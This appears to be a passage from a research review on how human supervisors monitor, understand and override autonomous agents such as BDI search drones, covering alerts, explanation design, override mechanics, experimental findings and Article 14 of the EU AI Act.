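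Relying on the drone's confidence is riskier. The drone in mission 3 was confident but wrong about the mist, so the display left out the details and images that might have exposed the mistake. Ranking by possible harm as well would help with a confident false sighting of a person, which can take a drone away from its search, though it would not have helped much with the mist.

The participants could not operate the display, and no mission had more than two simultaneous events.

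### Alerts and the loss of overview

An alert is much shorter than an explanation because it only has to direct the supervisor to a vehicle. Bahodi and colleagues tested alerts on people who could intervene. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and excluded one from the analysis who preferred to watch. The participants supervised three or six simulated robots that followed set paths across a map. Every five seconds, the software sent one robot off its path. Six seconds later, the robot either corrected itself or stopped. Participants could steer it back at any time, and they scored points for keeping the robots on course. In half the trials, a warning icon in a list beside the map marked any robot that had strayed.

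The warnings helped more when participants supervised six robots than when they supervised three. With six, the warnings reduced the median number of stopped robots from two to zero, and participants steered straying robots back about two seconds sooner. With three, participants reacted about one second sooner, and the number of stops did not change significantly.

However, more than half the participants said that when warnings were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to monitor them. Some scanned the map at first but stopped once they realised that watching the list was easier. Bahodi and colleagues warn that this habit leads to a loss of overview. They recommend placing alerts on the map and designing displays so that careful monitoring is not much harder than careless monitoring.

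In this experiment, ignoring the map was a good strategy because every robot that strayed triggered a warning. In a real fleet, some faults produce no alert, such as when the camera misses a cable. A supervisor who watches only the alert list will not look at the affected drone.

Participants also judged the robots to be more capable when there were six instead of three. The total number of faults was the same in both cases, so each robot had fewer on average. Real fleets would normally have more faults as they grew, so the experiment probably makes supervising six robots look easier than it is.

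The alerts identified the faulty robot but not the cause, which was enough because there was only one kind of fault and one remedy. A supervisor of search drones would also need to know the cause. One participant asked to be told how likely a robot was to correct itself, so that they could attend to another one.

### When a robot should report and when it should ask

Petersen and von Stryk (2011), in *An Event-based Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*, propose rules for deciding which messages reach the supervisor. They start from what the supervisor has to know. This includes the state of each robot (whether it works, what it is doing and whether it can finish its task) as well as the progress of the mission and how well the robots coordinate. The supervisor needs both kinds of information because robots that each work perfectly may still do badly as a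 team, for example if they all search the same room, and the supervisor may overlook one broken robot when the team is doing well.

Robots send two kinds of message. A notification tells the supervisor about an event and has one of three levels: information for normal events, such as finishing a room; warning for unexpected but uncritical ones, such as a task that takes too long; and error for critical ones, such as a failed sensor. A query gives the supervisor a part in a decision:

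| Type of query | What the robot does | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Chooses an option and acts after a set time unless the supervisor objects | It acts |
| Confirmation | Chooses an option and asks for approval | It waits |
| Supervisor decides | Lists the options without choosing one | It waits |

The veto leaves the person on the loop, while the other two put the person in the loop for that decision, so a fleet that relied on those two would stop whenever the supervisor fell behind. The time allowed for a veto can continue after the robot starts to act, so a supervisor may still be able to stop an action already under way.

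Policies control how many messages the supervisor receives. A supervisor can choose "send" or "do not send" for any type of event, topic or level of importance. Someone who trusts the robots could suppress all progress reports but keep the warning that a robot has made no progress. If two policies conflict, the newer one applies and the system marks the conflict for the supervisor to settle. Policies can also change automatically with workload. When many queries are waiting, the robots could stop sending veto queries, because these would expire before the supervisor noticed them.

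That last rule reduces clutter, but it also lets the robots make more decisions without a possible veto when the supervisor is busiest. This would be acceptable when a robot is choosing which of two rooms to search, but a drone about to abandon a possible victim should more safely hover and wait for an answer. The importance of a query should therefore determine whether the robots may withhold it, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend for explanations.

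Petersen and von Stryk illustrated their concept with rescue robots and robot football, but had not yet tested it on users. They suggest that inexperienced supervisors start by receiving everything and gradually turn off what they don't need. Supervisors would learn what the robots can report but would be overloaded at first, so training missions would be the best place to do this.

### Explaining a joint decision

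Suppose two search drones have to divide the river and the road between them. They exchange estimates of how long each would take to get there:

| | To the river | To the road |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Drone 2 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

The drones choose the division with the lowest total flying time. If drone 1 takes the river and drone 2 the road, the total is 16 minutes. If they swap, it is 11. Drone 1 therefore flies to the road, although it is closer to the river and could get there before drone 2.

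A supervisor may well ask why drone 1 took the road instead of the river. If the software applied the contrastive method to drone 1 alone, it would answer that the road was open and drone 1 preferred it. This is misleading, because the main reason is that drone 2 estimated it would need 12 minutes to reach the road. The foil is also incomplete, since another drone has to search the road if drone 1 does not. A better answer compares the two ways of dividing the search: "Drone 1 took the road because drone 2 would need 12 minutes to get there. Swapping would increase total flying time from 11 to 16 minutes."

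This answer lets the supervisor test the decision as they would test a single drone's. If drone 2 could reach the road in less than 7 minutes, swapping would be better. A supervisor who knows that the headwind on that route has dropped can correct drone 2's estimate, which may change drone 1's route. The supervisor can also dispute the rule. If the missing person is probably in the water, getting a drone to the river two minutes sooner may justify more flying time.

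The answer also affects how the supervisor should intervene. If they order drone 1 to the river and drone 2 does not learn of the order, both drones will search the river, leaving the road unsearched. An override of a joint decision has to apply to the whole division of work, and the display should show what the other drones will do as a result.

To produce such an answer, the software would have to record the estimates the drones exchanged, the divisions they compared and the rule they used. HAExA's assistant agent would be well placed to assemble this information because it receives reports from all the drones. In the delivery scenario, nearby drones decide which of them will collect a package by comparing their distance, battery and other deliveries. But the contrastive explanation in Mualla and colleagues' example includes only the fact that another drone has delivered the package, not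 why that drone was the better choice. They leave the details of coordination out of scope.

Software has coordinated teams that included real aircraft, though it is not clear that the software used BDI agents. FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft* describes a British trial flown from a site of the defence company QinetiQ. The pilot of a Tornado fighter managed three simulated aircraft and a former airliner that stood in for an unmanned aircraft. Baxter and Horn describe a system in which the operator sets the tasks and a team of software agents organises itself to carry them out. The operator can vary the agents' autonomy through an interface, and people tried the system in a detailed simulation. Unmanned Systems Technology (2013) reports a later demonstration in Wales, where QinetiQ's software directed two small real aircraft and shared decisions with a remote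 pilot, who had a display of the information available to the aircraft.

Such flights show that one person can direct a team of this kind, but they do not show that the person understands why the team divided its work as it did. When agents reorganise themselves during a mission, the supervisor may need to know the current division of work, the previous one, and which event caused the change.

A ship's systems raise the same problem. In *IMMENS*, Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues describe a design for the Royal Netherlands Navy in which a software agent called a manager represents each system, such as the radar or weapons. Each manager has its own beliefs and goals, and requests resources from the others. To prevent endless negotiation, another agent, the director, guides the discussion and decides which plan to propose to the officers in command. The officers make the final decision,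 so they are in the loop for these plans.

The director scores plans with a utility function, a formula that combines many measurements into one number. For example, the number of injured crew members affects a personnel safety score. If that score is low, the director can predict that a medical evacuation would improve the situation. It then requests plans for an evacuation from the managers and evaluates all the resulting plans together, because they may compete for the same resources.

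IMMENS explains a plan by highlighting connections. When an officer points to the medical evacuation on the display, the software highlights the helicopter that will carry it out, the helicopter's position on the map and the goal of keeping personnel safe. An officer who knows that the evacuation also needs something else can see that this connection is missing. The highlighting is quick to read and does not require the software to compose sentences. However, as Barnhoorn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show the kind of connection. A highlighted constraint might be essential to a goal or might prevent the ship from reaching that goal.

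Three experienced navy specialists saw a demonstration, and human-factors researchers took part in a separate workshop. In the scenario, a frigate escorted a valuable ship through a narrow strait, with three wounded crew members on board and two fighter jets approaching. Participants found the highlighting clear and informative, but disagreed that it gave them insight into the system's reasoning. They also found changes in the goal scores hard to interpret. One asked how to compare a large loss in anti-submarine warfare with a small gain in the safety of personnel.

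The participants' doubts seem justified. The highlighting shows what belongs to the chosen plan, but not which other plans the director considered or why they were worse. In the two-drone example, it would connect drone 1 to the road without mentioning drone 2's 12 minutes. Because the director makes the decision, the software could at least record the comparison in one place. That record may still have gaps, because security rules can prevent one ship's system from sharing information with another. An honest explanation would then have to state that a manager refused a request without giving the reason.

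Barnhoorn and colleagues report another source of error, which is that IMMENS cannot detect an order that an officer gives a colleague by voice. The plan on the display then differs from what the crew is doing, and an explanation can describe the agents' negotiation accurately but be wrong about what is happening on the ship. The same would happen if a rescue worker told a colleague by radio to search the road on foot. The drones would keep dividing the work as if nobody were there until the supervisor corrected that belief.

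## When to override: accepting right decisions and stopping wrong ones

An explanation helps a supervisor override well if it leads them to stop more of the agent's wrong decisions without stopping more of its right ones. Measuring this requires both the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor stops and the share of right decisions that they leave alone. Either rate alone can mislead, because a supervisor can reach 100% on the first by always intervening or on the second by never intervening.

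A decision counts as wrong here if the agent had a better option, regardless of what it believed or how things turned out. Flying along a river with a cable across it is wrong even if the drone happens to miss the cable.

### A worked example

Suppose that search drones make 100 decisions over several missions, and 20 of them are wrong. In this invented example, the supervisor deals with the decisions once without explanations and once with explanations that are persuasive but not very informative:

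| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions stopped (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 8 | 12 |
| Right decisions stopped (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Total mistakes by the supervisor | 16 | 14 |
| Cost, if a missed error costs 10 and a needless stop costs 1 | 88 | 122 |

The explanations reduce the total number of mistakes. With them, the supervisor accepts 97.5% of the right decisions, up from 90%, but stops only 40% of the wrong ones, down from 60%. A missed error might destroy a drone or leave someone in the water. If it is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the explanations increase the total harm by more than a third. They reduce it only if a missed error is less than 1.5 times as bad as a needless stop.

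At ten to one, the supervisor would do better still by stopping all 100 decisions, for a total loss of 80. Decisions with such high stakes should probably wait for a person's approval. Only a few decisions can wait, though, because a drone that always waits will not search much of the valley.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single decision. If p is the probability that the decision is wrong, stopping it is cheaper on average when

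```
p × cost of a missed error  >  (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop
```

If accepting a wrong decision would do as much harm as stopping a right one, the supervisor should stop any decision that is more likely to be wrong than right. If it would do ten times as much harm, they should stop any decision with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. Akash and colleagues used a building-search task in which one error lost more time than the other. Searching took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but anyone wearing light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. Heavy armour was therefore quicker on average whenever the chance of meeting gunmen was above 20%.

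Many researchers convert the two rates into measures called sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right decisions from wrong ones, and bias is their general tendency to accept or reject:

```
sensitivity = z(share of right decisions accepted) − z(share of wrong decisions accepted)
bias        = −½ × [z(share of right accepted) + z(share of wrong accepted)]
```

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A negative bias means a tendency to accept. In the example, the explanations raise sensitivity from 1.53 to 1.71 but also move bias from −0.51 to −1.11, so the supervisor catches fewer errors despite the higher sensitivity. A report that explanations made people "more accurate" may describe this situation.

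### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Most experiments that measured both how often people accept right decisions and how often they stop wrong ones used planning aids, not BDI agents. The aid recommends a plan for one or more uncrewed vehicles, and the participant either accepts it or chooses another.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A supervisor who has heard about a cable similarly has information that the machine lacks. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose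 with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this and four other early studies. Information about the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of the studies further information made it worse. Results for trust also varied. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in another study it rose when information about the agent's reasoning was shown, but not when uncertainty was.

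Australian researchers have since run a series of experiments that measure the two rates separately. In their task, a program called the Recommender advises which of two vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depends on three criteria (travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle), on the weight of each, and on conditions such as rain. At low transparency, the display shows only how the Recommender weighted the criteria. At high transparency, it also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, which conditions it took into account, and how much it added or subtracted for them.

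When the Recommender is wrong, it has omitted a condition or miscalculated its effect. At high transparency, a careful participant can find the error by comparing the map with the Recommender's graph, where a condition shown on the map will be missing or have the wrong number beside it. The supervisor of a BDI agent has a similar task when an explanation leaves out a fact the supervisor knows.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of these experiments. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, added two more and pooled the results of six. This table gives the effects of high transparency compared with low:

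| | People | Advice that was right | Accepting right advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Time for correct decisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 experiment | 131 | 75% | More often | No significant change | Shorter | Lower |
| 2025, first experiment | 73 | 80% | More often (92% against 88%) | No significant change | No significant change | Not compared |
| 2025, second experiment | 88 | 80% | More often | No significant change | Shorter | No significant change |
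| Six experiments pooled | | | More often | No significant change | Shorter | Lower |

Participants who could see more of the Recommender's reasoning consistently accepted more of its right advice, often in less time, but did not reject more of its wrong advice. In the pooled results, their sensitivity and trust improved, but they also became more inclined to agree.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, high transparency made participants reject wrong advice less often and lowered their sensitivity. The pooled analysis evidently leaves this experiment out, since all four of the earlier experiments in it showed better sensitivity, so the pooled figures may be somewhat too favourable.

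*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which high transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. People may examine the details only when they have a reason to doubt the advice. If so, explanations will help supervisors least when the drone is nearly always right. That would be consistent with the DroneResponse trials, in which most of the experts accepted a false sighting even with the video beside it.

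In the second 2025 experiment, transparency made no difference in participants' first block of 50 missions. By the last block, those with high transparency accepted more right advice, had better sensitivity and decided faster than those with low transparency. Supervisors may therefore need training in how to read explanations before the explanations help them. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite evidence that transparency does not make up for the harm done by time pressure or by having other tasks to do.

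These participants were students in the loop. They had to choose one of the two plans every time, and failing to answer counted as a mistake. For a supervisor on the loop, doing nothing lets the decision stand, so the only mistake inattention can cause is missing a wrong decision. The bias towards accepting is probably stronger for such supervisors, though these experiments did not test this. The experiments are also not typical of transparency research, since only six studies (35%) in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* had participants respond to a machine's proposals.

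### Confidence levels and details on request

If people check advice only when they doubt it, one remedy is for the machine to show how confident it is. In the 2024 experiment, half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When it was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants who saw confidence levels did no better overall than those who did not.

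Confidence levels can still be useful. If missed errors do far more harm than needless stops, it is sensible to reject more recommendations, right and wrong alike, when the machine is unsure. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless stop, even "highly confident" advice with a 10% chance of being wrong is narrowly worth stopping, unless the supervisor has other evidence in its favour. But confidence levels alone did not help participants tell which particular recommendations were wrong.

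Another remedy is to let supervisors ask for details, on the theory that people read more carefully when they have chosen to see the information. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments and found that it did not improve accuracy over showing everyone the same amount of detail. Participants asked for high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although they did not have to wait for it. About a quarter of participants in the second experiment never asked for it.

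They asked for it more often on missions that looked difficult to them, but not significantly more often on those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% for high-risk missions and 37% for low-risk ones). This is a problem for a display that shows details only on request. The supervisor of a drone flying along an apparently clear river does not face a decision that looks difficult, so they may never open the camera image.

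### What an override does inside a BDI agent

A participant who rejects the Recommender's plan gets the other plan, and that decision is final. Overriding a BDI agent, however, changes one part of what the agent stores. The agent goes on reasoning from the rest, so its next decision may undo the override.

Suppose that a boat crew tells the supervisor about a cable that the camera has missed. The supervisor blocks the river flight but does not correct the drone's belief that the river is clear. If the drone's program works like Jason and has a recovery plan that simply adopts a failed goal again, this happens:

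1. The command makes the action flyRiver fail, and the plan that contains it fails too.
2. The interpreter creates an event for the failure of the goal chooseRoute, and the recovery plan adopts the goal again.
3. The drone checks its context conditions. It still believes that the river is clear and the road is open, so both routes are applicable.
4. By default, it takes the first applicable plan in the program, which is flyRiver.

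The drone turns back towards the cable. It is following its program correctly from a false belief, though to the supervisor it seems to be disobeying. With a programming language that tries an untried plan after a failure, the drone would take the road this time. But it would still hold the false belief, and it could choose the river again the next time it needed a route.

Correcting only the belief can also fail. If the drone is already over the river when the supervisor deletes "riverClear", it will keep flying towards the cable, just as it keeps sweeping when its battery falls to 38%. The correction also may not last, because a camera that still cannot detect the cable will report a clear river again in the next cycle.

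A programmer can prevent this by storing the supervisor's report as a separate belief that the camera cannot erase, and adding it to the plan's context condition:

```
+!chooseRoute : riverClear & not closed(river) <- flyRiver.
```

The supervisor marks the river as closed and then stops the flight. When the drone adopts chooseRoute again, only the road is applicable. If the command to stop arrives first, the drone may choose the river again before it receives the closure update. Somebody also has to remove the mark once the cable has gone, or the drone will keep avoiding the river.

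### Matching the remedy to the reason

The beliefs, goals and preferences in the drone's explanation each suggest a different override, but something else usually has to change as well:

| Reason given by the drone | What the supervisor knows | Override | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the river is clear | A boat crew has reported a cable | Mark the river as closed | Stop the current flight |
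| Goal: searching this sector | Another team has found the person | Drop the goal findPerson | Give the drone a new goal, such as flying home |
| Preference: the river over the road | The person's car is beside the road | Put the road first | Decide whether this applies to one flight or to all later ones |
| Any of these, with no time to correct it | The drone is seconds from the cable | Take manual control | Make the drone choose again before it resumes |

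The supervisor needs to remove the highest goal that no longer applies. If the supervisor drops only searchBySector, the drone still has the goal of finding the person and may start another search.

To change a preference, the supervisor has to know what produced it. Suppose the display shows better coverage of the search area as the drone's reason for choosing the river, but the drone actually chose it because flyRiver comes first in the program. Lowering the river's coverage score, however far, would not change the drone's choice. An unfaithful explanation can therefore mislead the supervisor about how to correct a decision as well as why it was made.

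Manual control is the quickest override, but it leaves the most to correct afterwards. While the supervisor flies the drone away from the river, the program may keep the drone's old intention, with the sweep as the next step. When the supervisor hands back control, the drone could begin its sweep in the wrong place. It would be safer to discard the intention and have the drone adopt its goal again, so that it chooses a plan based on its current beliefs and position.

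If a supervisor disagrees with a decision but doesn't know which reason behind it is wrong, they may have to stop the drone somewhere safe and ask questions to find out before choosing a correction. The experiments with the Recommender gave people only one way to override, so they cannot show whether people would choose the right way if they had several.

### When people step in

A correct override can also be badly timed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied when 27 people intervened while supervising a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The display showed the robot's map, planned path, camera views and status, but not its reasons. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel, by setting a point for the robot to drive to.

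In each tunnel the robot met several difficulties and finally got stuck at a place the researchers had chosen in advance. They defined the right moment to intervene as ten seconds after it got stuck. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling or coming close to a wall. The others knew more about how such robots behave and gave it more time to recover.

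An early intervention may prevent a failure, or it may interrupt a robot that was about to recover. The study cannot fully distinguish these cases, because every recording ended in a failure and playback stopped as soon as the participant intervened. The analysis also appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each participant made four of them, which would make the evidence weaker than it looks.

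A message such as "Blocked ahead, trying the left passage" might give novices a reason to wait. If the robot were really stuck, the same message would delay a necessary override. Adding a time limit to the message, such as "will ask for help in 20 seconds", would reduce that risk.

### Robots that learn when to ask

A robot can ask for help instead of leaving the supervisor to decide when to step in. Many robots do this by a fixed rule. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes one that raises an alert if the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds. Such a rule does not account for whether the robot could recover by itself or whether a person could help.

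Their alternative is a neural network trained on records of 134 exploration runs, expanded with simulated interventions based on the 27 participants in the earlier study. It takes in the robot's recent movements and a map of its surroundings, and predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. A third output determines whether the robot asks for help.

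During training, the network gains between 6 and 11 points when a request for help leads to a useful intervention, depending on how much new area the robot then explores. It loses a point if the intervention leads to no progress, or if nobody responds and the robot manages by itself. Like the worked example, this scoring is based on a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Under it, missing a chance to get help is much worse than interrupting someone unnecessarily.

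Jiang and colleagues tested the system in simulation and with people supervising a physical robot. Compared with the fixed rule, it improved exploration, achieved more progress per alert and reduced the operators' workload. It also supported novices better without making experts perform worse.

The robot is not a BDI agent, but a programmer could use the same predictions in the context condition of a plan such as askOperator. The weakness is that the system measures success by progress. A robot stuck in a tunnel makes no progress, so it has reason to ask for help, but a drone flying steadily towards a cable it has not detected is still making progress and would not ask.

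### Moral decisions by a firefighting robot

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology studied overrides of decisions with moral consequences. In both, participants worked with a simulated robot that searched 14 offices in a burning building. The robot had to decide, for example, whether to evacuate a victim or put out the fire first, and whether conditions were safe enough to send in a firefighter. Neither thesis describes the robot as a BDI agent.

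For each decision, the robot scored how morally sensitive the situation was, using facts such as the temperature, the spread of the smoke and the number of victims. If the score was above a threshold, it left the decision to the participant, who was then "in the loop". Otherwise the robot decided for itself and the participant was "on the loop", able to take the decision over.

In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, Pietroianu (2024) explained the score to 20 people with a bar chart and gave another 20 the same information as text. The text group intervened 1.10 times on average, compared with 0.80 for the chart group, and trusted the robot more. Pietroianu interprets the extra interventions as a sign of healthy vigilance.

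The figures hardly support that. The thesis reports no significance test for the difference, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.4, and more than half of each group never intervened. The group that read text was also better educated and more inclined to trust technology in general. Most importantly, the thesis counts interventions without establishing whether they were right, so the extra ones could have been unnecessary.

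*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) compared explanations of the particular situation with general rules about when the robot hands over a decision. With 20 people in each group, interventions, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly. The two theses appear to share one group of 20, so their results are not independent.

Some of the general rules were poor reasons. One was used to explain why the decision was the participant's, but it stated that in similar conditions the score exceeds the threshold in 30.77% of cases, so it usually predicts the opposite. Both kinds of explanation covered who should decide, but not why the robot preferred one course of action. A participant could learn why the robot had kept the decision about evacuating a victim, but needed other information to judge whether evacuation was right.

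It is also harder to judge whether overrides are correct when the decisions are moral. In the vehicle experiments, the researchers knew which plan was better. There is no known right answer about whether to risk a firefighter's life for a badly injured person, and a participant may understand the robot's reasons perfectly and still weigh the lives differently. Researchers would need an agreed standard, such as the judgement of experienced fire officers, to judge which overrides were correct.

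### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, overriding some AI systems will soon be a legal matter as well. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

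- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

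A separate article requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first group is systems for listed uses, such as managing road traffic or electricity supply, dispatching emergency services, and some kinds of policing. The second is certain products, or their safety components, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

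Many of the systems that BDI researchers write about fall outside Article 14 or come under it only indirectly. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, which excludes naval planning software. Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 14 does not apply directly to drones and marine equipment as regulated products, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it makes further rules under aviation and marine law. A drone could still come under Article 14 directly if someone used its AI for one of the listed purposes.

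The article does not prescribe any form of explanation, so a provider need not explain decisions in terms of beliefs and goals. It also sets no minimum share of wrong decisions that the overseer should catch. A persuasive display that lowered this share from 60% to 40%, as in the worked example, would be hard to reconcile with the requirement about automation bias. However, a regulator would have to measure both rates to discover the problem.

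For a BDI agent, meeting the requirements to override and to stop safely also depends on what happens after the command. A stop button that cuts a drone's motors over a river does not bring the drone to a halt in a safe state. If the button makes it hover instead, the drone is safe only until its battery runs low or its program readopts the goal it was pursuing. For an override to last, the designer has to let the supervisor correct the belief, goal or preference behind the decision, and keep the agent from resuming until the supervisor has done so.

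## How studies measure whether an explanation helped

Few experiments on explanations have counted how many of an agent's wrong decisions people stopped and how many right ones they left alone. Most measured something easier, such as satisfaction, trust or workload, on the assumption that better ratings mean better supervision.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues propose a chain of effects as a hypothesis. Good explanations satisfy users and improve their mental model (their understanding of the system), and a better mental model leads them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. The US defence research agency DARPA used a similar chain in its explainable AI programme. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the programme also measured the AI's own capability, in case making a system explainable made it worse at its job.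 Several experiments suggest that a satisfaction rating cannot replace a test of performance, as it could if every link in the chain held.

### Satisfaction and trust ratings

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Users can be mistaken about this, since a plausible but invented reason may satisfy them as much as the real one.

To check their satisfaction questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each question belonged in it. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of significance with so few raters. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The test therefore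 does not show whether the questionnaire can distinguish an accurate explanation from a fluent but false one. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later presented their methods in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

Many researchers have also adopted the group's trust questions, which cover how people see the system, including how reliable and predictable it seems. Winikoff used them in his comparison of full and contrastive explanations. Both of his systems were always right, so one cannot tell from his scores whether people's trust was deserved or blind.

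### Rated and tested understanding

Self-ratings of understanding measure how confident people are that they understand. To test understanding itself, researchers can describe a new situation and ask what the system will do. For the search drone, they could ask what happens if its battery falls to 38% during a sweep. Anyone who answers that it turns back has misread the 40% rule, however highly they rate their own understanding. In the HAExA study of delivery drones, even the group that rated its understanding highest underestimated how many problems had occurred.

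Someone may answer a prediction test correctly for the wrong reason. A supervisor also has to know whether the drone should fly along the river, and the test measures only whether they can predict whether it will.

### Situation awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a task without warning, ask people what is going on, and compare their answers with the simulator's record. This measures knowledge directly, but the interruptions would disrupt a very short task, and the result depends on which questions researchers ask and how they mark the answers.

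In the DroneResponse trials, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang worked out who had been aware of both events by reading participants' written descriptions of the mission. A participant who had noticed the mist but thought it too minor to mention could have been counted as unaware.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after a task, which avoids interrupting them. The score is understanding plus available attention minus demand. Suppose someone rates understanding at 12, available attention at 18 and demand at 14, for a score of 16. If a new display makes the task feel easier and demand drops to 9, the score rises to 21, although the person understands no more than before.

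Wang and colleagues, who used SART in their study of a vibrating vest, cite research that supports this concern. In a direct comparison, SAGAT measured what people knew, while SART was more closely associated with their confidence. In ratings by control-room operators, demand and available attention overlapped with workload, but understanding did not.

### Workload

Studies usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. The "raw" score is the unweighted average of these ratings. A high score can show that a display is tiring to use, but a low score has more than one possible cause. For example, a supervisor who stops checking the camera images will probably report less effort. The performance rating can also mislead, because someone who unknowingly missed an error may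 believe they did well.

### When ratings improve and results do not

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues compared ratings with performance using a real BDI agent. A person and the agent had to find coloured blocks hidden in rooms and deliver six of them in a set order. They could not see each other, so they coordinated by message. In both versions of the task, the agent reported what it saw and did. In one version it also gave the goal of each action, for example that it was going to a room to search for an orange block. Each of the 16 participants did both versions once.

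Teams took an average of 596 seconds with explanations and 593 seconds without, but participants felt better informed with them. They rated their idea of what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without. Their rating of how well they understood the agent's reasons barely changed (5.9 with explanations, 5.7 without), although reasons were what the explanations added. Of the 16 participants, 15 thought the amount of information was about right with explanations, while ten thought it was too little without them.

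Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons why speed did not improve. Participants may have lost time reading, the agent's reasons may have been easy to guess from its actions, and luck in finding blocks may have hidden any benefit. The study was also small, and completion times varied so much that the results are compatible with a true difference of a minute in either direction.

They also compared participants' ratings of their team's performance with its actual performance. They found several negative correlations, as strong as −0.55, and concluded that people had judged performance poorly. However, they measured performance by completion time, where lower is better. Unless they reversed the times first, a negative correlation means that people who rated their team's performance higher tended to finish sooner.

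A later experiment at Delft University of Technology measured more outcomes. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, had 46 people lead a simulated search-and-rescue team. When a robot met an obstacle or a survivor, it acted by itself, gave advice or asked for advice. For one group, the robot used the styles of explanation that people in an earlier survey had ranked best for a team leader. For the other group, it picked a style at random each time. These are the average results:

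| Measure | Random style | Adapted style | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 5.32 | Yes |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.99 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 5.07 | 5.87 | Yes |
| Situation awareness, by SAGAT (out of 100) | 82.1 | 83.9 | No |
| Survivors saved | 34.4% | 36.2% | No |
| Times the leader followed the robot's advice | 6.17 | 4.70 | Yes |

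All three ratings improved, but awareness scores and the number of rescues did not. The awareness test was too easy to reveal much. A participant who placed the robot at map position (15, 15) when it was at (30, 30) still earned 6 points out of 10, and everyone scored above 60 out of 100. Kap had also designed the styles to give the same amount of information, so there was little reason to expect more rescues. Trust may have risen partly because the adapted robot always used the same style in the same type of situation.

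The last row of the table is the most surprising. The group that trusted the robot more followed its advice less often. Kap suggests that these leaders understood the advice better, which may be true, but the thesis does not establish which advice was good. (It also prints medians that point the opposite way from the averages, probably because the two groups' figures were swapped.)

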